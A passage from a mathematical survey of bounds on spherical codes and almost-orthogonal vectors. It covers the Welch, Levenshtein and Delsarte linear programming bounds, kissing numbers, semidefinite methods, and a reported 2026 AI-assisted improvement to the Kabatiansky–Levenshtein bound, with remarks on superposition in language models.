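ε^(2m) ≥ (N/D − 1) / (N−1)

With m = 1, this is the bound already derived. For larger m, it is nontrivial only if N exceeds D. When m = 2 and d = 768, D is 295,296, which is larger than GPT-2's vocabulary, so the bound is trivial for that vocabulary.

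Welch worked with complex vectors. For real ones, Tan (2016), in *Energy optimization for distributions on the sphere and improvement to the Welch bounds*, replaces 1/D by the larger number

A = (1·3·5···(2m−1)) / (d(d+2)···(d+2m−2))

which is the average of ⟨u, v⟩^(2m) for random unit vectors. His proof shows that no finite set has a lower average of these powers than the uniform distribution on the sphere, if the average includes each vector paired with itself. That explains why random vectors come so close to the limit on average. Tan notes that the inequality goes back to Venkov.

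Datta and colleagues searched by computer for seven vectors in the plane with the smallest total of sixth powers of overlaps, and the lowest they found was 15.3128. Welch's inequality gives a lower bound of only 12.25. Tan's improvement raises the bound to 15.3125, which explains almost all of the gap.

Jasper and colleagues say that the orthoplex, Levenshtein and similar bounds dominate Welch's higher-order bounds. This holds for moderate N but not for very large N, because Levenshtein's bound levels off. In 768 dimensions, Tan's version of the Welch bound with m = 4 overtakes Levenshtein's at about 15 billion vectors.

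### Alon's rank lemma

Turning the family into a single exponential limit requires a good choice of m. Alon (2009) does this with matrices in *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank*. He starts with an N × N matrix of rank d that has 1s on the diagonal and entries of size at most ε elsewhere, and raises every entry to the m-th power. The diagonal stays at 1 and the other entries shrink to size at most εᵐ. The rank grows to at most D, because every new row is a linear combination of products of m of the original d basis rows.

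Next choose m so that ε^(−2m) is about N. The off-diagonal entries are now no larger than about 1/√N, and for entries that small the Welch argument shows that the rank is at least about N/2. So D must be at least about N/2. Since D is no more than (e(d+m)/m)ᵐ, taking m-th roots shows that m is at most a constant times dε². And because ln N is about 2m·ln(1/ε),

N ≤ exp(C·dε²·ln(1/ε))

for some constant C, whenever ε lies between 1/√d and 1/2.

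The lemma also applies to matrices that are not Gram matrices. A network may read a feature with a different direction from the one that stores it, so the table of all readouts against all features need not be symmetric, but it still has rank at most d. If each readout returns at least 1/2 for its own feature and at most ε (with ε below 1/4) for any other, the number of features has a limit of the same form. Alon also uses the lemma to show that the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma is close to the best possible for arbitrary sets of points, because keeping N equally distant points nearly equidistant requires a dimension of order ln N / (ε² ln(1/ε)).

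### Three regimes

Together these bounds divide the possible tolerances into three ranges, according to how ε compares with 1/√d. If ε is a fixed fraction of 1/√d, the number of vectors grows at most in proportion to d. If ε is 1/√d or a fixed multiple of it, the limit is a power of d that rises with the multiple. At 1/√d the limit is about d²/2. At twice that overlap, the first bound in Tan's family to give any limit is m = 6, which allows about d⁶/6,300 vectors. The limit becomes exponential in d only when ε stays fixed as d grows.

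The table compares 1,024 dimensions with 4,096. The first row uses the Welch bound, the second uses Levenshtein's bound, and the last two use Tan's version of the higher bounds with the best choice of m.

| Largest allowed overlap ε | Upper limit, d = 1,024 | Upper limit, d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√(2d) | under 2,048 | under 8,192 |
| 1/√d | 525,312 | 8,392,704 |
| 2/√d | 1.9 × 10¹⁴ | 7.6 × 10¹⁷ |
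| 0.1 | 3.5 × 10²⁸ | 6.6 × 10¹¹³ |

In 1,024 dimensions, increasing the tolerance from 0.022 to 0.031 raises the limit from about two thousand vectors to half a million. "Nearly perpendicular" can refer to any of the three ranges.

At fixed ε, the upper and lower bounds both grow exponentially with dimension, but they are far apart. Alon's lemma limits the exponential rate to a constant times ε² ln(1/ε), while the greedy argument guarantees a rate of only ε²/2. For ε = 0.1 in 4,096 dimensions, the maximum number of vectors is between 7.1 billion and 6.6 × 10¹¹³.

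## How linear programming bounds the size of a spherical code

The proofs of Rankin's and Welch's bounds follow the same steps. Each applies a simple function to every entry of the Gram matrix, shows that the results must add up to at least a certain amount, and compares this with the most that N vectors could contribute. The function is the overlap t for Rankin's simplex bound, t + t² for his limit of 2d, and t² for Welch's bound. In the 1970s Philippe Delsarte found a way to search among all polynomials for the one that gives the lowest limit. Khare (2026) writes in *The entrywise calculus and dimension-free positivity preservers* that Delsarte began with binary codes. Delsarte, Goethals and Seidel (1977) then adapted the method to the sphere in *Spherical codes and designs*.

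### Gegenbauer polynomials

Every dimension d has its own sequence of Gegenbauer polynomials P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on, where Pₖ has degree k. The sequence starts with P₀(t) = 1 and P₁(t) = t, and the others follow from the rule

(k+d−2)·Pₖ₊₁(t) = (2k+d−2)·t·Pₖ(t) − k·Pₖ₋₁(t)

The next few are

P₂(t) = (dt² − 1) / (d−1)

P₃(t) = ((d+2)t³ − 3t) / (d−1)

P₄(t) = ((d+2)(d+4)t⁴ − 6(d+2)t² + 3) / (d²−1)

Every Pₖ equals 1 at t = 1. If t is the overlap of two random unit vectors, Pₖ(t) averages zero for every k ≥ 1. Any polynomial f has a unique expansion f₀ + f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + …, so f₀ is the average of f(t) over random pairs.

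Isaac Schoenberg proved in 1942 that applying Pₖ to every entry of the Gram matrix of unit vectors in d dimensions gives a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. In the plane this is a school formula. There Pₖ(cos θ) is cos kθ, so two vectors at angles θ and φ give the entry

cos k(θ−φ) = cos kθ · cos kφ + sin kθ · sin kφ

This is the overlap of two unit vectors at angles kθ and kφ, so the new matrix is also a Gram matrix. Gram matrices never have negative eigenvalues.

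In higher dimensions, harmonic polynomials take the place of cosines and sines. These are polynomials in the d coordinates whose second derivatives, one for each coordinate, add up to zero. Those whose terms all have degree k have an orthonormal basis S₁, …, S_M as functions on the sphere. By the addition theorem, S₁(u)S₁(v) + … + S_M(u)S_M(v) is a positive constant times Pₖ(⟨u, v⟩). So, up to this constant, the new matrix is the Gram matrix of the lists (S₁(u), …, S_M(u)). For k = 2, these lists amount to the tables of products used to turn Rankin's bound into Welch's.

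Delsarte's method uses only one consequence of Schoenberg's theorem: the entries of the new matrix add up to zero or more. This condition still depends on the dimension. For N perpendicular vectors, P₂ gives 1 on the diagonal and −1/(d−1) everywhere else, so the entries add up to N(d−N)/(d−1). This total is negative if N exceeds d, so there can be at most d perpendicular vectors.

### The bound and its proof

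Suppose that the coefficients f₁, f₂, … of a polynomial f are all zero or positive, that f₀ is positive, and that f(t) ≤ 0 for every permitted overlap t. Then

N ≤ f(1) / f₀

The proof sums f over all N² entries of the Gram matrix. The constant term contributes f₀N², and every other term contributes zero or more, so the total is at least f₀N². The N diagonal entries contribute f(1) each, and the other entries contribute zero or less, so the total is also at most N·f(1). Dividing f₀N² ≤ N·f(1) by f₀N gives the bound N ≤ f(1)/f₀.

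Delsarte and colleagues also showed that a set reaches the bound when two conditions hold. First, f must be zero at every overlap that occurs in the set, so the roots of a good polynomial indicate which overlaps a perfect arrangement would have. Second, for every k ≥ 1 with a positive coefficient fₖ, the entries of the matrix that Pₖ produces must add up to zero.

Multiplying f by a positive number does not change the bound, so we can set f₀ to 1. The bound is then 1 + f₁ + … + fₘ for a polynomial of degree m, because each Pₖ(1) is 1. The task is to make this sum as small as possible while keeping every fₖ at zero or above and satisfying

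1 + f₁P₁(t) + … + fₘPₘ(t) ≤ 0

for each permitted t. Once t is fixed, the values Pₖ(t) are just numbers, so every condition is linear in the unknown coefficients. Minimising a linear expression under linear conditions is a linear program, a standard problem for computers. There are infinitely many values of t, and Andrew Odlyzko and Neil Sloane handled this by imposing the condition at a finite set of points. However one finds a polynomial, the proof needs only a check that it meets the conditions everywhere.

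### From Welch's bound to d(d+2)/2

For an ε-almost-orthogonal set, the permitted overlaps run from −ε to ε, and f(t) = t² − ε² is never positive there. Since t² = 1/d + (1−1/d)P₂(t), the constant term is 1/d − ε², and the only other coefficient is positive. The bound is

N ≤ (1−ε²) / (1/d − ε²) = d(1−ε²) / (1−dε²)

which is the Welch bound solved for N. It requires ε to be below 1/√d, since otherwise f₀ is not positive.

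At ε = 1/√d, a polynomial of degree 4 works:

f(t) = t²(t² − 1/d)

For random pairs, t² averages 1/d and t⁴ averages 3/(d(d+2)). So

f₀ = 3/(d(d+2)) − 1/d² = 2(d−1)/(d²(d+2))

The other coefficients are f₂ = (d−1)(5d−4)/(d²(d+4)) and f₄ = (d²−1)/((d+2)(d+4)), both positive. Dividing f(1) = (d−1)/d by f₀ gives

N ≤ d(d+2)/2

A set that reaches this limit can have only the overlaps 0, 1/√d and −1/√d. The vectors of d/2 + 1 orthonormal bases form such a set if every vector has an overlap of ±1/√d with every vector of the other bases. Boykin, Sitharam and colleagues (2018) report in *Real Mutually Unbiased Bases* that this many bases exist whenever d is a power of 4, so a set in 4,096 dimensions can reach the limit. For complex vectors, the corresponding limit is d(d+1), according to *A short history of frames and quantum designs* (2017).

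Replacing 1/d by ε² in the polynomial gives Levenshtein's bound for N above d(d+1)/2. Its constant term stays positive until ε reaches √(3/(d+2)), which is why that bound levels off there. For larger overlaps, we can use

f(t) = (t² − ε²)(t² − a)²

and choose a to make the bound as low as possible. At ε = 2/√d the best a is about 1/(3d), and the limit is about 0.3d³. The improvement over Welch's higher-order bounds is large:

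| Dimension d | Limit at ε = 2/√d from Tan's version of Welch's bounds | Limit from the degree-6 polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.9 × 10¹⁴ | 327 million |
| 4,096 | 7.6 × 10¹⁷ | 20.7 billion |

Tan's bounds correspond to polynomials of the form t²ᵐ − ε²ᵐ. At this ε, their average over random pairs is negative until the degree reaches 12, and the resulting limit grows as d⁶. The squared factor keeps f close to zero at the small overlaps that most random pairs have, so the average of f is positive at degree 6 and the limit grows only as d³.

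### Levenshtein's polynomials

For spherical codes, overlaps can take any value from −1 to ε. Levenshtein found a suitable polynomial for every dimension and every ε. *Kissing numbers* (Boyvalenkov, Dodunekov and Musin, 2015) describes the family. Each polynomial f has a single root at ε and double roots at smaller overlaps, and those of even degree also have a single root at −1. Because f does not change sign at a double root, it is never positive between −1 and ε. Levenshtein chose the double roots using orthogonal polynomials closely related to Gegenbauer's, and proved that all the coefficients are positive. As ε increases, the degree rises by one at a time.

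The degree-3 case was already in the 1977 paper. For ε from zero up to just below 1/√d, the polynomial (t−α)²(t−ε) with α = −(1+ε)/(1+dε) gives

N ≤ d(1−ε)(2 + (d+1)ε) / (1−dε²)

In two dimensions with ε = 0.309, α is −0.809 and the bound is exactly 5. The two roots, ε and α, are the overlaps between distinct vertices of a regular pentagon.

No polynomial of the same degree as Levenshtein's, or up to two degrees higher, gives a tighter upper bound, but one of still higher degree sometimes does. In *Next levels universal bounds for spherical codes*, Boyvalenkov, Dragnev and colleagues (2019) improve the bounds by skipping two degrees and adding terms of the next two. They also explain why a linear programming proof for the 600-cell, a regular solid with 120 corners in four dimensions, needs a polynomial of degree 17. In *Levenshtein-type bounds for (a, b)-avoiding spherical codes*, Boyvalenkov,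 Cherkashin and colleagues (2026) extend the construction to codes in which no two vectors have an overlap within a chosen interval. Their bounds depend on conditions that one has to check for each choice of dimension and interval.

### Exact kissing numbers in 8 and 24 dimensions

The kissing number of a space is the largest number of equal balls that can touch another ball of the same size without overlapping. Seen from the centre of that ball, the centres of any two of the surrounding balls must be at least 60° apart, so the kissing number is the size of the largest spherical code with ε = 1/2. Newton and David Gregory argued about the three-dimensional case in 1694. Newton's answer, 12, was right, but the first complete proof came in 1953.

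In eight dimensions, 240 balls fit. Their directions are those of the shortest vectors of the E₈ lattice: 112 with two coordinates equal to ±1 and the rest zero, and 128 with all coordinates equal to ±1/2 and an even number of minus signs. The overlaps between them are −1, −1/2, 0 and 1/2. A polynomial that proves 240 to be the maximum must be zero at all four, with double roots at −1/2 and 0 to avoid a change of sign:

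f(t) = (t+1)(t+½)²t²(t−½)

Odd powers of t average to zero over random pairs, so only the even part of f, t⁶ + t⁴/4 − t²/8, contributes to f₀. In eight dimensions, t², t⁴ and t⁶ average 1/8, 3/80 and 1/64, so f₀ = 1/64 + 3/320 − 1/64 = 3/320. Since f(1) = 9/4, the bound is (9/4)/(3/320) = 240.

In 24 dimensions, the shortest vectors of the Leech lattice give 196,560 directions, with overlaps of −1, ±1/2, ±1/4 and 0. A polynomial of degree 10 with roots at these values gives an upper bound of exactly 196,560. Levenshtein and, independently, Odlyzko and Sloane found this proof and the corresponding one for 8 dimensions in 1979. Bannai and Sloane then used the conditions for equality to show that both arrangements are unique up to rotations and reflections, in *Uniqueness of certain spherical codes* (1981).

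Above two dimensions, Delsarte's method gives the exact kissing number only in dimensions 8 and 24, as *Positive definite functions in distance geometry* (2009) notes. The table compares bounds from Boyvalenkov, Dodunekov and Musin with the current records in Vallentin's *Conic optimization for extremal geometry* (2025).

| Dimension | Levenshtein's bound | Improved linear programming bound | Best upper bound by any method | Largest known arrangement |
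|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.285 | 13.184 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 26 | 25.558 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 48 | 46.345 | 44 | 40 |
| 8 | 240 | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| 24 | 196,560 | 196,560 | 196,560 | 196,560 |

### Pair statistics that no arrangement has

Delsarte's method uses only a code's pair statistics. For each overlap t, let A(t) be the average number of other vectors that have overlap t with a given vector in the code. For every k, the sum of A(t)·Pₖ(t) over all overlaps, plus 1 for the vector itself, must be zero or more. By linear programming duality, the best bound the method can give is the largest value of 1 plus the sum of the A(t) over all non-negative numbers A(t) that meet these conditions, whether or not an actual set of vectors has those numbers.

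In four dimensions with ε = 1/2, Levenshtein's bound of 26 corresponds to a hypothetical code in which each vector has on average 9.45 others at overlap 0.5, 11.32 at −0.211 and 4.23 at −0.789. These averages meet the conditions for k up to 8 but fail at k = 9, where the sum is about −1.16. No such code therefore exists, and a polynomial that includes P₉ can lower the bound. Arestov and Babenko proved in 2000 that the lowest bound any polynomial can give is 25.558, so some set of averages with that total meets every condition. Combining these averages, suitably weighted, with those of the known 24-vector arrangement gives a total of exactly 25 and still meets every condition, so Delsarte's method cannot rule out a code of 25 vectors.

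Yet the method is exact in four dimensions if the condition is two-sided, so that pairwise overlaps must be at most 1/2 in absolute value. The limit is then d(d+2)/2 = 12 vectors, and choosing one vector from each of the 12 opposite pairs among the 24 reaches it. The remaining uncertainty concerned only codes whose vectors do not all come in opposite pairs.

In *The kissing number in four dimensions*, Musin (2005) ruled out a 25th ball by adding some geometry to Delsarte's argument. He used a polynomial of degree 9 that may be positive for overlaps below −0.608. Vectors whose overlap with a given vector is that low lie in a small cap on the opposite side of the sphere, and at most six fit there. For each number of vectors from zero to six, he calculated the most they could add to the sum, and the resulting bound was below 25.

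### Bounds from triples of vectors

Pair statistics do not record which pairs share a vector. Three overlaps u, v and t can occur together in a triangle of unit vectors only if

1 + 2uvt − u² − v² − t² ≥ 0

If two vectors each have an overlap of 0.9 with a third, their overlap with each other is at least 0.62. In 2008 Christine Bachoc and Frank Vallentin introduced a bound that uses such constraints on triples of vectors.

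Take one vector e of the code as the north pole. If x and y are two others, with heights u = ⟨e, x⟩ and v = ⟨e, y⟩, subtract from each its part along e. The remainders lie in a space of d−1 dimensions. After rescaling to length 1, they have the overlap

(t − uv) / √((1−u²)(1−v²))

where t = ⟨x, y⟩. Schoenberg's theorem applies to these new overlaps, with the Gegenbauer polynomials for d−1 dimensions. It still applies if we multiply each vector's contribution by any function of its height. Each degree k therefore gives a whole family of inequalities, one for every such function. In the optimisation problem, the single coefficient fₖ becomes a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. This makes the problem a semidefinite program, which takes more computation than a linear program but is still solvable by standard methods.

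An early success of semidefinite bounds concerned a code of ten points in four dimensions, the midpoints of the edges of a regular simplex, whose largest overlap is 1/6. Levenshtein's bound shows only that the largest overlap among ten points must be at least 0.136. Bachoc and Vallentin (2007), in *Optimality and uniqueness of the (4,10,1/6) spherical code*, used semidefinite bounds to prove that 1/6 is the smallest possible and that only this arrangement achieves it. Cohn and colleagues have since proved that codes with 56 points in 20 dimensions and with 50 and 77 points in 21 dimensions are optimal. They also used semidefinite bounds for their code in 1,024 dimensions, which repeats the pattern of the 24 vectors in four dimensions.

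Computers solve semidefinite programs only approximately, and an approximate solution may slightly violate the conditions, so it does not prove a bound by itself. Vallentin describes how to turn it into a proof by computing the solution to very high precision, identifying which eigenvalues should be exactly zero, and then rounding to a nearby solution in exact numbers.

The Lasserre hierarchy extends the method to sets of four or more vectors. It is a sequence of semidefinite programs that starts with Delsarte's bound and uses larger sets at each step. For any spherical code problem, it eventually gives the exact maximum. De Laat, Leijenhorst and de Muinck Keizer computed its second step, which uses sets of up to four vectors, and obtained exactly 24 for the kissing number in four dimensions. They also showed that the arrangement of 24 vectors is unique, and lowered the upper limit in six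 dimensions, where the best known arrangement has 72 vectors, from 78 to 77.

Each step requires much more computation than the last, and Vallentin expects further progress to depend on carrying out the higher steps. The known bounds leave wide gaps even in moderate dimensions. In 16 dimensions, the best known arrangement has 4,320 balls and the best upper bound is 7,320.

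## The gap between the best proofs in high dimensions

Nobody can find the best arrangement case by case in thousands of dimensions, so mathematicians fix the allowed overlap ε and compare the exponential rates at which the number of vectors can grow as the dimension d becomes large. Rates here use natural logarithms unless stated otherwise. Greedy selection guarantees a rate of −½ ln(1−ε²), which is about ε²/2 for small ε. The best upper limit on the rate dated from 1978 until an AI model improved it in August 2026. For small overlaps, the improvement is tiny and the upper limit is still several times the guaranteed rate.

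### The Kabatiansky–Levenshtein bound

Let θ be the smallest allowed angle, so that ε = cos θ, and let

a = (1 − sin θ) / (2 sin θ)

Grigory Kabatiansky and Vladimir Levenshtein proved that the rate of a spherical code is at most

(1+a) ln(1+a) − a ln a

They used Delsarte's method with a polynomial that amounts to f(t) = (t−ε)·g(t)². Since g(t)² is never negative, f(t) is never positive when the overlap t is at most ε. The hard part is choosing g so that the Gegenbauer coefficients of f also meet Delsarte's conditions.

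Alexander Barg gives a geometric version of the corresponding proof for binary codes in *Comments on the recent improvements of the MRRW bounds*, and the same steps work on the sphere. The spherical proof uses the space of all polynomials of degree at most L on the sphere, which has dimension D. It assigns each point x of the sphere a unit vector in this space, built from the Gegenbauer polynomials P₀ to P_L centred on x. The overlap of the vectors for x and y is g(t), where t = ⟨x, y⟩.

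Multiplying a Gegenbauer polynomial by t gives a combination of the polynomials one degree lower and one degree higher. The coefficients of these combinations form a square matrix with L+1 rows, whose largest eigenvalue Λ is the largest root of P_{L+1}. If the weights in the attached vectors come from the corresponding eigenvector, then (t−Λ)·g(t)² has no negative Gegenbauer coefficients, so its sum over all N² pairs of code vectors is nonnegative.

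Now add up (t−ε)·g(t)² over the same pairs. Each vector paired with itself contributes 1−ε, and every other pair contributes zero or less, so the total is at most N(1−ε). But the total is also at least (Λ−ε) times the sum of g(t)², because the remaining part is the sum that cannot be negative. The values g(t)² are squared overlaps of N unit vectors in D dimensions, and by the argument behind the Welch bound they add up to at least N²/D. Therefore, if Λ is greater than ε,

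N ≤ D(1−ε) / (Λ−ε)

So the bound is essentially the dimension of a space of polynomials whose degree is just high enough for the largest root to exceed ε. If L grows as a·d, the largest root tends to 2√(a(1+a))/(1+2a), and (ln D)/d tends to (1+a) ln(1+a) − a ln a. Setting the root equal to cos θ gives the value of a above.

For angles below about 63°, first restricting the code to a well-filled cap of the sphere gives a slightly better bound. At 60°, this lowers the rate from 0.4014 to 0.4009 in base 2. The restriction makes no difference near 90°.

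### How the bounds compare near 90°

For small ε, a is about ε²/4, and the upper limit on the rate becomes approximately

(ε²/4)(1 + ln(4/ε²))

This has the same form as Alon's limit from the rank lemma, a constant times ε² ln(1/ε), but with the leading constant fixed at 1/2. It is larger than the guaranteed rate of ε²/2 by a factor of about ln(1/ε) + 1.19, which grows without limit as ε shrinks. Because this factor multiplies the exponent, it has a huge effect on the number of vectors.

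The table gives natural-log rates from *The Rate of the Delsarte Bound for Binary Codes and Spheres*. The fourth column is the lowest rate that any polynomial in Delsarte's method can prove, which Andrew Salmon determined in that paper in October 2026.

| Largest overlap (angle) | Guaranteed rate | Kabatiansky–Levenshtein bound | Exact limit of Delsarte's method | Third column divided by second |
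|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (84.3°) | 0.005025 | 0.017595 | 0.017589 | 3.50 |
| 0.25 (75.5°) | 0.032269 | 0.083936 | 0.083708 | 2.60 |
| 0.5 (60°) | 0.143841 | 0.277913 | 0.274903 | 1.93 |
| 0.9 (25.8°) | 0.830366 | 1.082632 | 1.078928 | 1.30 |

The gap can also be expressed in dimensions. The known proofs don't settle whether a very large number of vectors with overlaps of at most 0.1 could fit in a space with 3.5 times fewer dimensions than greedy selection needs.

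### What this means in 4,096 dimensions

For d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, the two rates give a lower estimate of about 870 million vectors and an upper estimate of 2 × 10³¹. The lower estimate is the greedy count for a spherical code. The rate behind the upper estimate holds only as d goes to infinity, and convergence is slow, so that estimate is not a proved upper bound for this dimension.

The reason is where the roots lie. The formula gives a = 0.0025, which means polynomials of degree 10 in 4,096 dimensions. But in that many dimensions, the largest root of P₁₁ is only about 0.081, and P₁₆ is the first Gegenbauer polynomial with a root above 0.1. Each extra degree multiplies the dimension D by a few hundred. *One Discrete Gaussian Sample in 2^(n/2+o(n)) Time* (2026), which requires a bound with a computable error term, likewise starts from Levenshtein's formula for a given dimension instead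 of the limiting rate.

That formula, with a polynomial of degree 31, limits a spherical code in 4,096 dimensions to about 9.2 × 10⁴² vectors. Halving this for the two-sided condition gives 4.6 × 10⁴². The largest 0.1-almost-orthogonal set therefore has between 7.1 billion and 4.6 × 10⁴² members. The upper bound is far below the 6.6 × 10¹¹³ given by the higher Welch bounds, but it is still about 33 orders of magnitude above the lower bound.

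### Whether random directions are nearly optimal

According to one argument in discussions of superposition, random directions are already so close to perpendicular that careful placement could hardly improve on them. The reasoning is that each vector excludes a cap of the sphere around itself, so the number of vectors cannot exceed the number of caps that fit. Solving for the overlap gives about √(2 ln N / d) for the best arrangement of N vectors in d dimensions, which is also the largest overlap a typical vector has in a random set.

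The caps in this argument are too large to give an upper bound. A cap that contains every vector too close to u extends to the full angle θ. The caps of two permitted neighbours can then overlap heavily, so nothing prevents the total area of all the caps from being many times that of the sphere. Once no further vector fits, the caps must cover the sphere, which is the greedy argument. The supposed upper bound therefore only shows that an arrangement of at least that size exists. It agrees with the random formula because both come from the area of the same cap.

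Caps centered on the vectors are certain not to overlap only if their angular radius is at most half the smallest angle allowed between vectors. Counting these smaller caps gives an upper limit of roughly (2/(1−ε))^(d/2) on the number of vectors, but in 4,096 dimensions with ε = 0.1 that limit is more than 10⁷⁰⁰.

For moderately large sets, careful placement can make the largest overlap much smaller than random choice does. In 4,096 dimensions, 2,049 suitably chosen orthonormal bases contain 8,392,704 vectors, and no two of them overlap by more than 1/64, or 0.0156. In a random set of that size, the worst pair overlaps by about 0.12, more than seven times as much, and a typical vector overlaps with its closest neighbour by more than 0.08.

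For larger sets, the smallest possible value of the largest overlap is unknown. With 21 billion vectors in 4,096 dimensions, greedy selection achieves a largest overlap of about 0.103, while the degree-6 polynomial bound proves only that it must be at least about 0.031. In the limit of large d, the Kabatiansky–Levenshtein bound does not rule out sets as large as the greedy ones at ε = 0.1 whose largest overlap is only 0.049.

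For a fixed maximum overlap, greedy selection gives a number of vectors that grows exponentially with dimension, and despite decades of work nobody has found a family of arrangements with a higher exponential rate. Random directions achieve the same rate once those that overlap too much are removed. This is some evidence that they are close to the best possible, but the question is still open.

### The improvement of August 2026

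For 48 years, no improvement to the Kabatiansky–Levenshtein bound changed its exponent. OpenAI cites refinements by Cohn and Zhao in 2014 and by Sardari and Zargar in 2024, which improved the bound only by factors that do not grow exponentially with the dimension. Then an internal version of OpenAI's model Astra lowered the exponent for every overlap between 0 and 1. This was one of ten results, whose tokens would together have cost about $2,000 at the company's prices. According to OpenAI, people prepared the manuscripts with the same model, which then wrote a computer-checkable version of each proof in the language Lean.

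At 60°, the case of the kissing number, the upper limit on the rate in base 2 fell from 0.400944 to 0.396602. The new bound on the number of vectors therefore halves relative to the old one with every 230 extra dimensions. *A Note on Sphere Packing Bounds for Tuple Lattice Sieving* (Laarhoven, 2026) lists both values and uses them to limit the memory needed by certain algorithms that search for short vectors in lattices. As the angle shrinks towards zero, the construction behind the new limit also gives a better bound on the largest fraction of flat space that equal balls can fill. That fraction is now known to fall at least as fast as 2^(−0.6044d), compared with 2^(−0.5991d) before.

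Barg describes the new idea as moving from packing vectors to packing subspaces. The old proof attaches a single vector, and so a line, to each point x of the code, while the new one attaches a subspace of dimension m. For a spherical code, this subspace can be a space of harmonic polynomials of degree k on the directions perpendicular to x. When k = 0, the polynomials are constants and the subspace is a line, as before. When k = 1, they are linear functions and the subspace has dimension d−1.

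In place of g(t)², the new proof uses a measure of how much two subspaces overlap: the trace of the product of the projections onto them. A subspace paired with itself now contributes m instead of 1. By the same argument as for the Welch bound, the total over all pairs is at least N²m²/D. Repeating the steps of the old proof gives

N ≤ D(1−ε) / (m(Λ−ε))

The bound is m times smaller for the same D and Λ, and m can grow exponentially with d. But Λ is also smaller for a given degree L, so L has to increase to bring Λ back above ε, which increases D.

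The subspace must also move with the code point, so that any rotation that takes x to y takes the subspace at x to the subspace at y. The overlap of two subspaces then depends only on t, and the proof remains an instance of Delsarte's method. Bachoc and Vallentin had used the same kinds of harmonic polynomials in their bounds from triples of vectors, but they kept one base point fixed, which turned the coefficients into matrices. Barg remarks that nobody had anticipated that the coefficients would remain single numbers if the subspace moved. People also hadn't expected Delsarte's method to yield further improvements. A numerical study Barg published with David Jaffe in 2001 had suggested that the old binary bound was the best the method could give, but the calculation was not precise enough to detect the small improvement that was possible.

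### Binary codes and quantum channels

Alrabiah and Guruswami improved the bounds for binary codes at the same time as OpenAI, using what looks like a completely different method. They imagine sending each codeword through a channel that turns every bit into a quantum state. Information theory limits how many codewords a receiver can tell apart. If the code's minimum distance is large enough compared with the channel's error rate, this limit applies to the code itself.

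Barg shows that the simpler of the quantum argument's two bounds is identical to the simpler of OpenAI's. With noisy states, the output for each codeword lies almost entirely in a subspace that depends on the codeword, and the outputs for all codewords together lie almost entirely in one larger space. The dimensions of these two spaces have the same exponents as in OpenAI's construction, so the ratio of the dimensions gives the same bound. The only difference is that OpenAI's argument packs the subspaces exactly, while the quantum argument allows a small probability of error.

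Gay, Jeronimo and Liu (2026), in *The Honeycomb Framework for Code Bounds*, soon lowered the binary bound again by using a larger family of subspaces.

The binary results give a first indication for small overlaps. Codewords that differ in 45% of their places have an overlap of 0.1 when written as vectors. The old upper limit on the rate of such codes, in base 2, was 0.0252661, and the new one is 0.0252574. The guaranteed rate is 0.0072256.

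### How little changes at small overlaps

The gain on the sphere at small ε is the amount by which dividing by m lowers the rate, minus the amount by which a larger L raises it. Let L = a·d and k = b·d. When a and b are both small, keeping Λ above ε requires a to be about ε²/4 + 2b, so the attached subspaces raise a by 2b. This adds about 2b·ln(1/a) to the rate, while dividing by m subtracts b(1 + ln(1/b)). The net reduction is largest when b = a², where it equals a², or about ε⁴/16.

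At ε = 0.1, the rate falls by six millionths. This matches Salmon's table, where the rate goes from 0.01759504 to 0.01758891. Multiplied by 4,096 dimensions, the difference would lower the bound by 2.5%, and halving the bound would take more than 110,000 dimensions. At 60°, the same calculation for 4,096 dimensions lowers the bound by a factor of more than 200,000.

Even the 2.5% is not available in 4,096 dimensions, because the best degree for the attached polynomials, k = b·d, would be about 0.03, and the degree must be a whole number. Choosing k = 1 divides the bound by 4,095 but requires L to rise by about two, which multiplies D by more than 50,000. The best k does not reach 1 until the dimension is around 160,000, so the old construction is still better for almost-orthogonal directions at the size of today's language models.

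### The limit of Delsarte's method

Salmon's theorem rules out any large further gain from the same method. Part of the reason is elementary. When a polynomial f is scaled so that its average over random pairs of vectors is 1, Delsarte's method gives the bound f(1). The polynomial is positive only for overlaps above ε, which are exponentially rare among random pairs, and it never exceeds f(1). For its average to be 1, f(1) must be at least 1 divided by the probability of an overlap above ε. This is the greedy count for a spherical code, so Delsarte's method cannot give a smaller bound.

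To find the exact limit, Salmon uses a further restriction on how quickly f can concentrate its values on large overlaps. He derives it from a transform of f. The logarithm of this transform at any point is at most its average over any circle centered there. The largest function that satisfies this condition and stays below two known upper bounds has an exact formula in terms of elliptic integrals. The resulting lower bound on the rate matches the upper bound he gets by extending OpenAI's construction. The same theorem answers a question Barg raised in September about the quantum approach. If the channel may use states with any number of dimensions, the best bounds from this approach converge to the limit of Delsarte's method for binary codes.

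For ε = 0.1 the limit is 0.01758891, which matches the bound from the first level of OpenAI's construction to eight decimal places. Samorodnitsky proved in 2004 that the method cannot give a bound below 0.0113, which is more than twice the guaranteed rate. A proof that uses only information about pairs of vectors therefore cannot close the gap for spherical codes.

The theorem leaves two possible ways to get a smaller limit. First, it covers only the one-sided condition. The two-sided condition allows more polynomials, because f may also be positive for strongly negative overlaps. Second, special classes of arrangements can have smaller limits. The shortest vectors of a lattice, for example, have pairwise overlaps of at most 1/2 in absolute value, apart from opposite pairs. Kominers has proved a limit of 0.27421 for them, slightly below the 0.27490 that Delsarte's method gives at 60°.

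The other possibility is to use triples or larger groups of vectors, as semidefinite bounds do. These bounds are never weaker than Delsarte's and are often stronger, but nobody knows how they behave as the dimension grows. Gay and colleagues describe the same obstacle for binary codes, where stronger methods exist but their exponential rates are too hard to work out.

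## Equiangular lines, tight frames and other exact constructions

Some arrangements reach the upper bounds exactly. One of the smallest consists of the six lines through opposite corners of an icosahedron. If φ is the golden ratio, (1+√5)/2, they run along the vectors

(0, 1, φ), (0, 1, −φ), (1, φ, 0), (1, −φ, 0), (φ, 0, 1), (−φ, 0, 1)

Each vector has squared length 1 + φ² = φ + 2, and every inner product between two of them is φ or −φ. After the vectors are rescaled to length 1, every inner product has absolute value φ/(φ+2) = 1/√5, or about 0.447. The Welch bound for six vectors in three dimensions is √(3/15), which is also 1/√5.

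Lines through a common point are equiangular if every pair meets at the same angle. Each line contains two opposite unit vectors, and the choice between them affects only the signs of overlaps. A set of equiangular lines therefore amounts to a set of unit vectors whose overlaps all have the same absolute value ε.

### What equality in the Welch bound requires

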